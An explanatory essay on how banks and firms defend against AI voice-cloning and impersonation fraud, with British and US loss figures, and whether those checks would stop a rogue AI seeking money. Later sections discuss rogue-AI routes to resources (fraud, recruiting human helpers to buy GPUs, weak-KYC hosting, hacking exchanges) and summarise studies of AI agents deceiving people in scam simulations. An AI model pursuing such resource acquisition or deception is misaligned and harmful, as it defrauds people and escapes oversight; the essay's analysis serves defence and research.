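# Bank and company defences against AI impersonation fraud, and whether they would hinder a rogue AI

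## How impersonation fraud moves money and where the checks sit

Impersonation fraud is taking money or access by posing as a person or organisation the victim trusts, such as a bank, the police, a supplier or the victim's boss. It is much older than AI, but AI has made the disguise easier. Software can now write fluent messages in somebody's style, generate a moving face for a video call, and clone a voice, which means using a recording of a particular person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. According to U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, an advice page for business customers, a skilled attacker may need as little as three to ten seconds of recorded speech. Criminals can often take it from speeches, podcasts or company videos.

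Banks, regulators and companies are changing how they confirm identity and release money, partly in response to AI impersonation fraud. The measures include phoning people back, delaying payments, refunding victims where the law requires it, and in some cases no longer treating a voice as proof of who is calling. These measures also interest AI safety researchers, who worry about AI systems that escape human control and then need money. Because a criminal gang and a runaway AI system are very different attackers, a check that stops one may not stop the other, depending on where in the fraud it acts and how hard it is for the attacker to try again.

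### One fraud in six steps

In an invented example, a payments clerk at a furniture importer with 120 staff gets a phone call on a Friday afternoon from someone who sounds exactly like the managing director. The caller says a supplier has changed banks and will sell a container of stock to somebody else unless £28,000 arrives that day.

Bankers call this CEO fraud. The sum is roughly the average loss per case in *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the yearly statistics from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. Similar frauds have happened. In one that U.S. Bank recounts, a company's finance chief authorised a $243,000 transfer after an urgent call in the chief executive's cloned voice.

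An impersonation fraud has to pass through six steps before the fraudster has usable money, and at least one check acts at each step.

| Step | In the invented case | Check | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A cloned voice rings the clerk | Voice authentication | Software compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. |
| Persuasion | The caller pleads urgency | Callback | The clerk phones the supposed requester on a number already on file, never one supplied with the request. |
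| Authorisation | The clerk enters the payment | Second approver | A colleague must release any payment that the clerk sets up. |
| Transfer | The company's bank sends £28,000 | Name check on the payee | The bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. |
| | | Payment delay (hold) | The bank keeps back a suspicious payment before releasing or refusing it. |
| Receipt | The money lands in a mule account | Know-your-customer (KYC) checks | A financial firm checks a person's identity before opening an account. |
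| | | Account monitoring | The bank looks for suspicious movements and can freeze the balance. |
| Conversion | Somebody withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency | Mandatory reimbursement | Payment firms must refund an eligible victim after the money has gone. |

Voice authentication would not help the clerk, because banks run it on their own phone lines. It applies only if the fraudster calls the bank posing as a customer, and even then a cloned voice imitates what the software measures.

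A callback does not depend on how good the imitation is. If the clerk hangs up and rings the director's usual number, the real director answers and knows nothing about a container. But the clerk may not make the call, and the fraudster tries to prevent it. U.S. Bank's list of warning signs includes urgency, insistence on secrecy and attempts to discourage verification. A second approver helps because the fraudster must also deceive someone who was not on the original call. It helps less if the clerk believes the story and the colleague approves the payment on the clerk's word.

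In Britain the money would then probably go by Faster Payments, a system that transfers money between banks almost at once. British banks run a name check called Confirmation of Payee, which would flag a mismatch if the caller had given the supplier's name with a stranger's account number. A careful caller would give the account's real name and explain why it was unfamiliar, perhaps by saying it belonged to the supplier's freight agent, and the check would then show a match. A hold can delay the payment even when the name matches, and in that time the director might land and switch on a phone, or the clerk might mention the payment to somebody.

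A mule account is an account that fraudsters use to receive and pass on stolen money. Its holder may be an accomplice, someone who lent the account for a fee, or another victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a case from March 2025 in which an elderly house buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for more than $1.3 million in an email that appeared to come from the company handling the sale. The owner of the receiving account was the victim of a separate scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI's recovery team got the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer with the sending bank, which recalled it.

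So one freeze interrupted two thefts, which gives fraudsters a reason to want a steady supply of new accounts. KYC checks are supposed to restrict that supply, though criminals now try to pass them with deepfaked faces. The checks don't stop a genuine customer from letting someone else use their account, so the bank has to rely on monitoring to catch that. UK Finance's members recorded the disruption of 12,438 money mules in 2025.

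Money is much harder to recover once it has become cash or cryptocurrency, so the FBI's team tries to act quickly by asking banks to freeze transfers that victims have just reported. In 2025 it opened 3,900 of these cases, covering $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58%. That rate applies only to cases where the team had an account to pursue, and the frozen sum equals only about 3% of all the losses in that year's complaints.

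Reimbursement comes last and recovers nothing from the thief. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, describes the reimbursement rule that took effect in October 2024. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000 a claim. According to UK Finance, firms refunded 88% of the losses within the rule's scope in its first year. The rule covers individuals, charities and microenterprises (the smallest businesses), but it excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

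With 120 staff, the importer is too big to qualify. That exclusion probably partly explains why victims of CEO fraud got back only 20% of their losses in 2025, while people who paid fraudsters posing as police or bank staff got back 80%.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Bankers and regulators sort payment fraud by who gives the instruction to pay. In an unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission, for instance with stolen card details or a hijacked online banking login. In an authorised fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. When the victim sends it by bank transfer, this is usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The clerk's £28,000 payment is an example.

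Much of bank security, including passwords, one-time passcodes, fingerprints and voiceprints, checks that the person giving an instruction is the customer. In APP fraud that person is the customer, so these checks correctly pass, and making them more accurate would not help. The bank needs to find out whether the customer is right about who will get the money and why, which it cannot see directly. Callbacks, name checks and holds are attempts to test what the customer believes, or at least to give them time to realise they are mistaken.

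UK Finance reports that British banks stopped £1.68 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1. It gives no matching figure for authorised fraud, which would be hard to compile because a payment that a deceived customer makes willingly looks much like any other.

UK Finance further divides APP fraud into two types. In "malicious redirection", the payer means to pay a genuine person or firm and the fraudster diverts the money, as in CEO fraud, fake invoices and calls from a false bank or police officer. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes to the party the payer intended, but that party is a fraud, such as a bogus investment fund, an invented lover or a seller with no goods. Name checks and on-screen warnings can help expose a redirection, but they are much less effective when the victim believes in the payee and the name on the account is the one the victim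 expects.

Impersonation occurs on both sides of this split. The FBI describes investment scams that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and company heads, and losses from these would count as investment scams in British statistics.

The line between authorised and unauthorised payments is also sometimes unclear. Criminals often trick people into reading out a one-time passcode, then use it to add the victim's card to a digital wallet and spend with it. These payments count as unauthorised even though the criminal got the passcode by deceiving the victim. Firms that gave feedback to Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's system for paying from a bank account through third-party apps, reported that newer scams increasingly blur the two categories.

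### How much money fraudsters take

British victims lost £1.28 billion to payment fraud in 2025, in about 4.1 million confirmed cases. Unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose 19% to £576.4 million.

The rise came entirely from malicious payee fraud, where losses grew 35% to £437 million. Losses in the four redirection categories totalled about £139 million, just under a quarter of APP losses, down from more than half in 2020. Losses to fraudsters posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million. CEO fraud came to £5.6 million in 197 cases, the fewest since comparable records began in 2020. This type of fraud, which struck the furniture importer, was becoming rarer in Britain over the same years that voice cloning became cheap.

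The 19% rise may partly reflect scams from earlier years, because UK Finance dates a fraud by when the bank closes the case, and victims of investment scams can take years to notice. Frontier Economics dated scams by when they happened and found that losses over Faster Payments fell after October 2024.

American figures come from complaints that victims choose to file, so they are not directly comparable, but they show the opposite trend. The FBI's complaint centre received just over a million complaints in 2025, reporting losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from the year before. Business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a business email account to redirect payments, accounted for $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion. Losses to people posing as government officials almost doubled, to $798 million.

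The FBI also gave AI its own section for the first time, so there are no earlier figures to compare. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. Most of that, $632 million, was lost to investment scams. Business email compromise with a reported AI element accounted for 135 complaints and $30 million in losses, around 1% of all business email compromise losses. Victims lost a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, where a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

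Counts of "AI fraud" are too unreliable to confirm that AI impersonation of executives is as small a problem as this suggests. The FBI's figure depends on victims noticing that AI was involved, and the FBI says many do not. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for the same year.

### Why a rogue AI might want money

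A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation. Researchers usually discuss this possibility as loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and China's AI safety governance framework as policies that explicitly address it. A rogue AI would have practical reasons to acquire resources, meaning money, accounts or computing power. It has to run on somebody's machines, and renting machines costs money. Money could also pay for software, services and human helpers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the capabilities that researchers should assess.

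Fraud is often suggested as a source of money for a rogue AI because it needs no body, very little capital, and mainly persuasive text and speech, which language models produce well. An AI might also try something like North Korea's scheme of placing IT workers in remote jobs under false pretences, which the FBI found had hit dozens of companies. All of this is a hypothesis, and the Singapore document describes the results so far as early evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. A rogue AI would also face the same six steps as the caller who rang the furniture importer. A script and a voice might get it through contact and persuasion, but to receive the money it would need to pass a KYC check, take over an existing account, or find a person willing to lend one.

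## Two views of what the new defences show

Banks designed callbacks, holds and account checks to stop people, and almost all the evidence on how well they work comes from their use against people. On the hardening view, the new checks show that institutions have noticed a danger and adapted to it, and a rogue AI would run into the same checks as a criminal. On the human-paced view, the checks succeed because attackers are limited by the number, speed and working hours of the people doing the deceiving. Success against gangs would then be weak evidence of how well the checks would work against a rogue AI.

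Few authors argue for either view about payment controls in particular. Those closest to the hardening view write about AI risk in general and mention money only briefly. The clearest statement of the human-paced view concerns criminals who use AI and does not discuss rogue AI. Applying these arguments to callbacks or payment delays is therefore mostly inference.

### The case for hardening

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a full version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They regard AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, which people can control without drastic policy. They think the main defences against misuse have to be "downstream" of the AI model, at the point where an attacker uses its output against somebody.

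Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. An attacker scans social media for employees of a large company, asks a model to write each of them a persuasive email, and then uses the passwords that some give away. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and a model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud. A model strict enough to refuse would also refuse honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training don't have this problem, because they act on the attack itself. Defenders developed these measures against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the measures to need strengthening against AI, but see no reason to change the basic approach.

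They then extend the argument to misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They argue that the same downstream defences would help, and they list "financial controls" among the existing layers of protection, which is the closest they come to discussing bank checks. But the passage is about AI systems that organisations have deployed and given decisions to make, not an escaped system phoning a payments clerk. They also call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

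Still, extending this to bank checks is fairly natural, because a callback reaches the real director whether the first caller was a criminal with cloning software or an AI working for itself.

The hardening view also assumes that institutions will adapt, and liability is the obvious candidate for what would make them do so. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to a company, and the firms with poor safety records lost licences or left the market. The harms of a recommendation algorithm are hard to trace, and regulators were slow to act. Payment fraud looks more like the car crash, since each theft has a date, a sum, a sending bank and a receiving bank. No rule made the banks pay until Britain introduced its mandatory reimbursement scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss that scheme, and they note that liability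 has limits, including uncertainty about what caused a harm.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite the falls in pedestrian accidents and smoking in Britain as examples of successful adaptation to older dangers, though the fall in smoking took decades. They sort adaptations into three kinds, which fit payment fraud well. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or more expensive to attempt, as KYC checks do by restricting the supply of accounts. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, as callbacks, second approvers and holds do. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds, for instance by freezing the stolen money or refunding the victim. They also apply the scheme to loss of control, but their worked example is a gradual handover of decisions to AI in companies and governments, so it also leaves out an AI that steals.

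Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their position in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Their argument that AI will change the economy slowly rests on the time organisations take to adopt it, and they accept that an attacker can skip that process. They also concede that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and attackers held the advantage for a while. They add that governments have underinvested in resilience. So even the strongest advocates of hardening see it as something institutions have to pay for and organise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

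### The adaptation buffer

Hardening takes time, so its success depends heavily on how much warning defenders get. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), called this warning period the adaptation buffer, meaning the time between when defenders learn of an AI capability and when attackers can use it widely.

The buffer exists because the cost of matching any fixed level of AI performance falls quickly, even as the cost of training the very best model keeps rising. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. Trying to keep a fixed capability from criminals permanently therefore becomes harder and more intrusive each year, and Toner thinks governments should use the buffer to prepare. They can lengthen it by temporarily delaying the open release of new capabilities or by forecasting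 dangerous ones earlier. Her examples are hacking and biological weapons, but a bank would be using the same kind of buffer if it stopped accepting voices as proof of identity before cloning tools became common.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured this interval for hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. On 70 short hacking tasks, an open-weight model from June 2026 did about as well as closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

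The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the lag for deceiving people could be longer or shorter. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI in general. That is little time for a bank to replace its phone security, let alone for a regulator to consult on a rule. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a similar estimate from a senior UK AISI official, at a time when financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI.

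The defences may hold even if the buffer is short. Suppose important AI advances reach users every six months and institutions need two years to respond to each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses this kind of mismatch mathematically and finds that it doesn't by itself make existing safeguards inadequate, because they may already cover the new behaviour. Callbacks, for instance, already cover cloned voices, although every improvement in cloning weakens voice authentication. The mismatch also doesn't show that the gap between AI and its controls is growing. The gap grows only if capability increases faster than control when both are measured on the same scale.

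A more serious problem with applying the buffer argument to rogue AI is that the buffer depends on criminals mostly getting capabilities late. A rogue AI might be one of the newest models, escaped from the company that built it, and then defenders would have only the time since its developers found out what it could do. Toner herself says the argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there.

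### Shutting a rogue AI out of the computing supply

Supporters of the hardening view can point to another barrier. A rogue AI that stole money would still have to spend it, and would probably want to spend much of it on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. When AI safety researchers debated this on an online forum in 2024, one participant thought that the crimes would be hard to stop but that payments for computing power would be relatively easy to stop. He added that an AI running more copies of itself would be easier to detect.

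Another participant partly disagreed. He thought rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to eliminate, because they could recruit people to buy chips in shops, set up fake AI companies, or find hosting firms that ask few questions. But he also thought the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled newer chips more carefully. A third participant mentioned having rented three servers the week before, each with eight high-end GPUs, without any KYC check.

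So the disagreement was mainly about scale. Chip controls might keep a rogue AI small without eliminating it, and a small one might need only modest sums, which makes the bank checks more relevant again. The 2024 exchange also assumed future controls, and the servers rented without a KYC check suggest that these were not in place then.

### What would count as hardening

The claim that "society is hardening" is hard to test as it stands, because supporters could count any new rule as evidence for it and dismiss any new fraud as a temporary setback. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country can therefore harden against scam call centres without hardening against an AI.

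The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Refunding victims adds to resilience in this sense, because it spreads a loss that could have ruined somebody. But the thief still has the money, so refunds would hinder a rogue AI trying to acquire resources only indirectly, by giving banks a reason to stop the next payment.

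A narrower definition would be that a defence hardens society against a given attacker if it lowers the amount of money that attacker can get and use, across all channels, and if the reduction lasts once the attacker has had time to adjust. Several findings could count against a claim of hardening in this sense:

- Losses fall in the defended channel and rise by a similar amount in another, which is displacement.
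- Losses fall for a year and then recover as attackers learn the new procedure.
- The defence works only by using up the attacker's working hours, and tests with automated attackers show no comparable effect.

On the narrower definition, the number of banks that have adopted a check would not be enough to show hardening. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) separates the outcome researchers care about from the capacities they think produce it, and adopting a check belongs with the capacities. The fall in British fraud losses over Faster Payments after the reimbursement rule is evidence of hardening against gangs on this definition, provided the gangs didn't steal the difference elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of hardening against an AI.

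According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), whether an AI capability crosses the danger threshold depends on the resilience of the society exposed to it. An attacker that works entirely online can choose which country to target, so strong checks in Britain might only lead a rogue AI to look for victims in a country without them.

### The case that the defences stop only human-paced attackers

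The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan explained the labour argument soon after ChatGPT appeared, in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). They first ask why scammers kept sending emails from Nigerian princes when nearly everybody knew the scam. The researcher Cormac Herley had offered an answer in 2012. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but persuading someone to send money takes days or weeks. An absurd opening drives away everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer doesn't waste time on people who will back out at the end.

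That reason disappears if a language model holds the conversations. A scammer can then send a believable message and talk to everyone who replies, including people who would have recognised the prince story as a scam. Manish Goregaokar, a software engineer, makes the same point about more elaborate scams in *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an interview with the finance writer Patrick McKenzie. He describes a fake employer that takes a programmer through several rounds of interviews and steals the programmer's email login when they sign a confidentiality agreement. Criminals could always have done this, but it used to be expensive.

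The argument doesn't apply to every scam. *Victim as a Service* (2025) sorts scams by how long and how deeply the scammer has to engage with the victim. Fake prize and parcel fee scams need the least engagement. Criminals already send them out in bulk and often collect the money with little individual work, so AI saves little labour there. It could save much more in romance and investment scams, but people were still doing most of that work when SC World's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* quoted a researcher who studies them. The scammers she studied asked for money after about 60 exchanges, seemed to manage well enough with forced labour, and were "still human-scale". She expected AI could change this.

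None of these authors claims that callbacks or holds would fail against a rogue AI. That conclusion needs a further step, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a gang spends £2,000 of its members' time on each attempt at CEO fraud, and one attempt in ten brings in £28,000. The gang's average income is £2,800 per attempt, which leaves a profit of £800. If a bank then introduces a check that halves the success rate, average income drops to £1,400, so the gang loses £600 per attempt and gives up. The bank then sees almost none of this type of fraud.

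An AI that spends £20 on each attempt would still make £1,380. The check that drove the gang out of business would only halve the AI's income, and the AI could make up the difference by trying twice as often. More attempts wouldn't help against a check that nobody gets past. This calculation also leaves out the cost of receiving accounts, which software may not make cheaper. But both views can fit the same statistics, because a large fall in fraud could come from a check that is hard to beat or from one that only makes fraud unprofitable for people.

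### How an AI attacker could differ from a gang

An AI could make many attempts at once. Schneier and Raghavan imagined one scammer with a laptop running hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel, at all hours and in every language. Machine labour is already cheap in some fields. In the UK AISI hacking tests, a human expert would have needed roughly 20 hours for the long network attack. A long run cost about $85 with one leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with one open model, which got less far. Fraud is a different task, though, and an attacker attempting a thousand thefts at once would need somewhere to send the money and would give banks many more chances to notice a pattern.

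A rogue AI could also copy the signals that people rely on, such as a familiar voice, a face on a video call, or knowledge of a private detail. This concern led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn about banks that accept voiceprints. Estimates of how much recorded speech a good copy requires vary a lot. McKenzie thought that imitating a randomly chosen chief executive might be difficult without thirty minutes or more of speech, far above the three to ten seconds in U.S. Bank's advice, though the two may be assuming different standards of quality. He pointed out that the listener often doesn't know the boss well, so the voice of a man in his forties with the right regional accent may be enough, and that costs pennies. But gangs can buy the same tools, so the ability to copy these signals separates AI fraud from older fraud more than it separates a rogue AI from a gang.

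An AI could also be more persistent than a human scammer, who has shifts, bad days and a boss who wants results. According to McKenzie, criminals who steal an email login have usually sold it or cashed in quickly, but a patient attacker could read years of someone's messages and wait for the week in which they sell a house. Patience matters most against holds. A delay of a few days takes up a gang's staff time, because somebody must keep the victim calm and convinced. An AI could keep reassuring the victim at almost no cost, though the victim would still have those days to talk to a friend.

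An AI might also learn across attempts. If one copy discovers that a certain bank asks a certain question, every copy could have a good answer the same day. Gangs learn too, and McKenzie describes scam operations as businesses with targets and training, so an AI's advantage would be speed. There is some evidence from 2026 that current systems would do this badly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and the ability to model adversaries. An attacker probing a bank's fraud monitoring would need all of these. Banks also rarely explain a refusal, which makes it hard to learn from a failed attempt, and copies that share a method also share its weaknesses.

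Apart from these four differences, arrest does not deter a rogue AI in the way that it deters a person. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an act hard to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which imposes a penalty afterwards. Criminal law provides the second kind, but nobody can imprison a program, and whether the threat of deletion would influence one depends on its goals. Deterring a rogue AI therefore depends mostly on denial. Human helpers are an exception, since someone who lends an account to a rogue AI can go to prison just as they could for lending it to a gang.

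These differences are hypothetical, and no one has yet seen a rogue AI commit fraud. UK AISI found that AI models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

### A third possibility

Both views are about whether an attacker can deceive someone into paying. This may be the wrong focus, for two reasons that support opposite conclusions.

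The main barrier to fraud may come after the deception, when the criminal has to move the money. According to McKenzie, a bank's compliance department aims to make this difficult enough that the criminal has to identify himself or an accomplice. It doesn't need to catch every illegal payment to do so. This pushes criminals towards gift cards and cryptocurrency, where the checks are weaker. A gift card system that lets an honest customer move $500 can also let a criminal move $50,000 by repeating the purchase a hundred times. If this is right, a bank that wanted to stop a rogue AI would do better to spend money on KYC and account monitoring than on callbacks.

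The less comfortable reason is that a rogue AI may not need to deceive bank customers. It could break into a cryptocurrency exchange, as North Korean hackers do, or lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom in bitcoin. McKenzie notes that specialist brokers help victims buy the cryptocurrency and pay. The AI could also steal computing power directly, and might then need very little money.

A rogue AI that can write software could instead earn the money by selling its work online. One objection from the forum debate is that companies would be running similar systems, and competition between them would push prices down towards the cost of the computing power. A rogue AI with extra costs for hiding might then make no profit. That argument assumes a mature market, and early sellers could do better.

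Some AI systems already have permission to move money. UK AISI examined more than 1,000 public software interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, newly published interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transactions rather than only read or analyse data. If an agent with that kind of access went wrong, it could misuse its own authority without impersonating anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about financial controls applies most directly to this situation.

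### Questions that divide the views

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which researchers can test.

| Question | Finding that would favour hardening | Finding that would favour the human-paced view |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI replace the labour? | People still have to do the long or difficult parts of a con. | AI runs whole cons with little or no human help. |
| Can AI copy the signal? | Banks and companies stop relying on voices and faces before copies become routine. | They keep accepting them as proof. |
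| Can AI defeat the procedure? | Staff make the callback even under heavy pressure. | Persistent or well-informed callers often get them to skip it. |
| Can AI outlast the delay? | Victims or banks discover the fraud during the hold, however patient the attacker is. | The attacker keeps the victim convinced until the bank releases the payment. |
| Can AI move to undefended channels? | Total takings fall across channels and countries. | The takings reappear where the checks are weaker. |
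| Does liability make banks adapt? | Banks that pay for losses keep improving their checks as attacks change. | Banks treat refunds as a running cost, or prepare only for frauds they have already paid for. |

The questions are not equally important. The hardening view could be right even if AI replaced all the labour and copied every voice, as long as staff made their callbacks. But if staff often skip the callback and victims stay convinced while a payment is on hold, cheap labour becomes decisive, because the attacker can keep trying until it finds such people.

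Schneier and Raghavan believed that "defense can and will catch up" after a bad period. How long that period lasts depends partly on who is liable for the losses. A bank that has to refund its customers has a reason to react to new kinds of fraud, but it reacts to losses, and a rogue AI that took small sums from many banks might not cost any one of them enough to notice.

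## How much of a scam AI can run without human labour

The view that bank checks stop only attackers who work at human speed depends on AI replacing the people who do the deceiving. Romance-baiting is a good test because it uses so many people. A scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers write most of the messages.

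### Who does the work in a scam compound

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The insiders described a scam with three stages. First, workers send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. Next, they pose as an invented person, usually rich and attractive, and send friendly messages every day for weeks or months. Once the victim trusts this person, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior scammer, who brings the victim onto a fake investment site, shows them false profits, often lets them withdraw a little real money, and presses for larger and larger sums.

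In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% contacted and befriended victims. The other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical work. Most of the labour was therefore scripted text conversation. One survivor described copying and pasting dialogue the bosses had supplied.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said that their operation used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine. Tools that would let one worker answer several victims at once were only at the pilot stage. No insider reported a compound that had fully automated the befriending. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than the AI models.

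Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. They predict "end-to-end automation" at one point, but elsewhere expect people to keep handling the final extraction, because insiders thought it needed improvisation and was too valuable to risk.

These reasons for keeping people apply to gangs. A rogue AI would have no trafficked workers whose cost it could compare with that of AI, and no senior colleague to take over, so the gangs' choice is weak evidence of whether AI could do the work.

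### A week of conversation with an AI agent

Gressel and colleagues then tested the befriending stage directly. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten others withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study, which left 22 people from 12 countries, most of them with degrees.

Each participant chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent that used Anthropic and OpenAI models current in early 2025, but the researchers told participants that both partners were people and that the study was about how relationships form online.

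The human and AI partners followed the same seven-day plan, based on scammers' playbooks with the romance removed. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. The AI agent wrote short, informal messages with human-like delays, kept track of earlier chats and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app in place of the fake investment site.

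Participants trusted the AI more than their human partner overall (p = 0.007). They also reported more emotional trust in the AI and a stronger connection to it, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. About 46% (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI recommended, while 18% (roughly four) installed the one the human partner recommended.

Some participants briefly suspected that the partner was an AI, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

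The sample is very small, and the comparison with people is the weakest part of the result. The human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and were chatting as part of an ordinary job. They also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

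The participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas real targets can ignore the first message, and most presumably do. But the researchers think their participants were more digitally literate than typical victims, which would make the deception harder. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that software, with nobody writing its replies, could hold a week of daily conversation with people who believed it was human. Such conversation is much of the daily work of the 87%.

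### Simulated scam calls

Romance-baiting takes longer than the call to the furniture importer's payments clerk did. Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, built an AI agent for short calls like that one, in which the caller claims to be from a health insurer, a government office or the police.

Badhe tested the agent on simple scripted programs, one compliant, one sceptical and one cautious, and never on real people. The agent was connected to speech software, but the evaluation ran in text. A run counted as a full success if the agent completed four steps, such as gaining trust and eliciting sensitive information, without the underlying model refusing or losing track of the conversation. Averaged over five types of scam, the full success rate was 49% with Claude 3.7, 60% with GPT-4 and 69% with Llama 3, an open-weight model. Scams that impersonated an authority had the lowest success rate with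 every model.

These percentages mostly reflect how often a model stays in role to the end, not how often it would deceive somebody, because the scripted program playing the victim has no money to lose and no beliefs to change. The exact figures are also doubtful. Badhe reports 20 runs for each combination of model and scam, so every percentage should be a multiple of five, but most are not.

Badhe's comparison with real calls is more useful. Five people read 50 of the agent's transcripts and 50 transcripts of real scam calls without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, they rated the real calls 3.9 for persuasiveness and the agent's 3.6. The models are now old, so the agent's slightly lower score in 2025 is not much reassurance. But the raters were judging how convincing a transcript looked, which is easier to do calmly on a page than during a call.

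### Persuading people to give away real money

The best evidence that AI can persuade people to give money comes from charity fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes for the best performers.

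The researchers gave 2,888 online participants a £1 bonus and had each of them chat by text, typically for about ten minutes. Some participants talked to a canvasser, some to the AI, and a control group chatted about something unrelated. Everyone could then give any part of the £1 to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave larger amounts.

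So a model can persuade people to give away real money through conversation, without human help, and do it better than professional fundraisers. Fraud differs from this study in ways that could matter a lot. The participants had only just received the £1 they gave. The charity was genuine, so the AI had no false identity to maintain. No bank warned the participants, and no colleague had to approve the donation. A clerk sending £28,000 has more to lose and usually has a procedure to follow.

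The same researchers' larger experiments on political opinions help explain the AI's advantage. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

This limits what the donation result implies for impersonation. An AI posing as a company director would have to write at human speed, because sending 300 words in a second would make it look like a machine. On this evidence, it might then do about as well as a very skilled person, and its advantage would lie mostly in running many scams at once. Gressel and colleagues' agent also wrote short, slow messages, and participants still preferred it.

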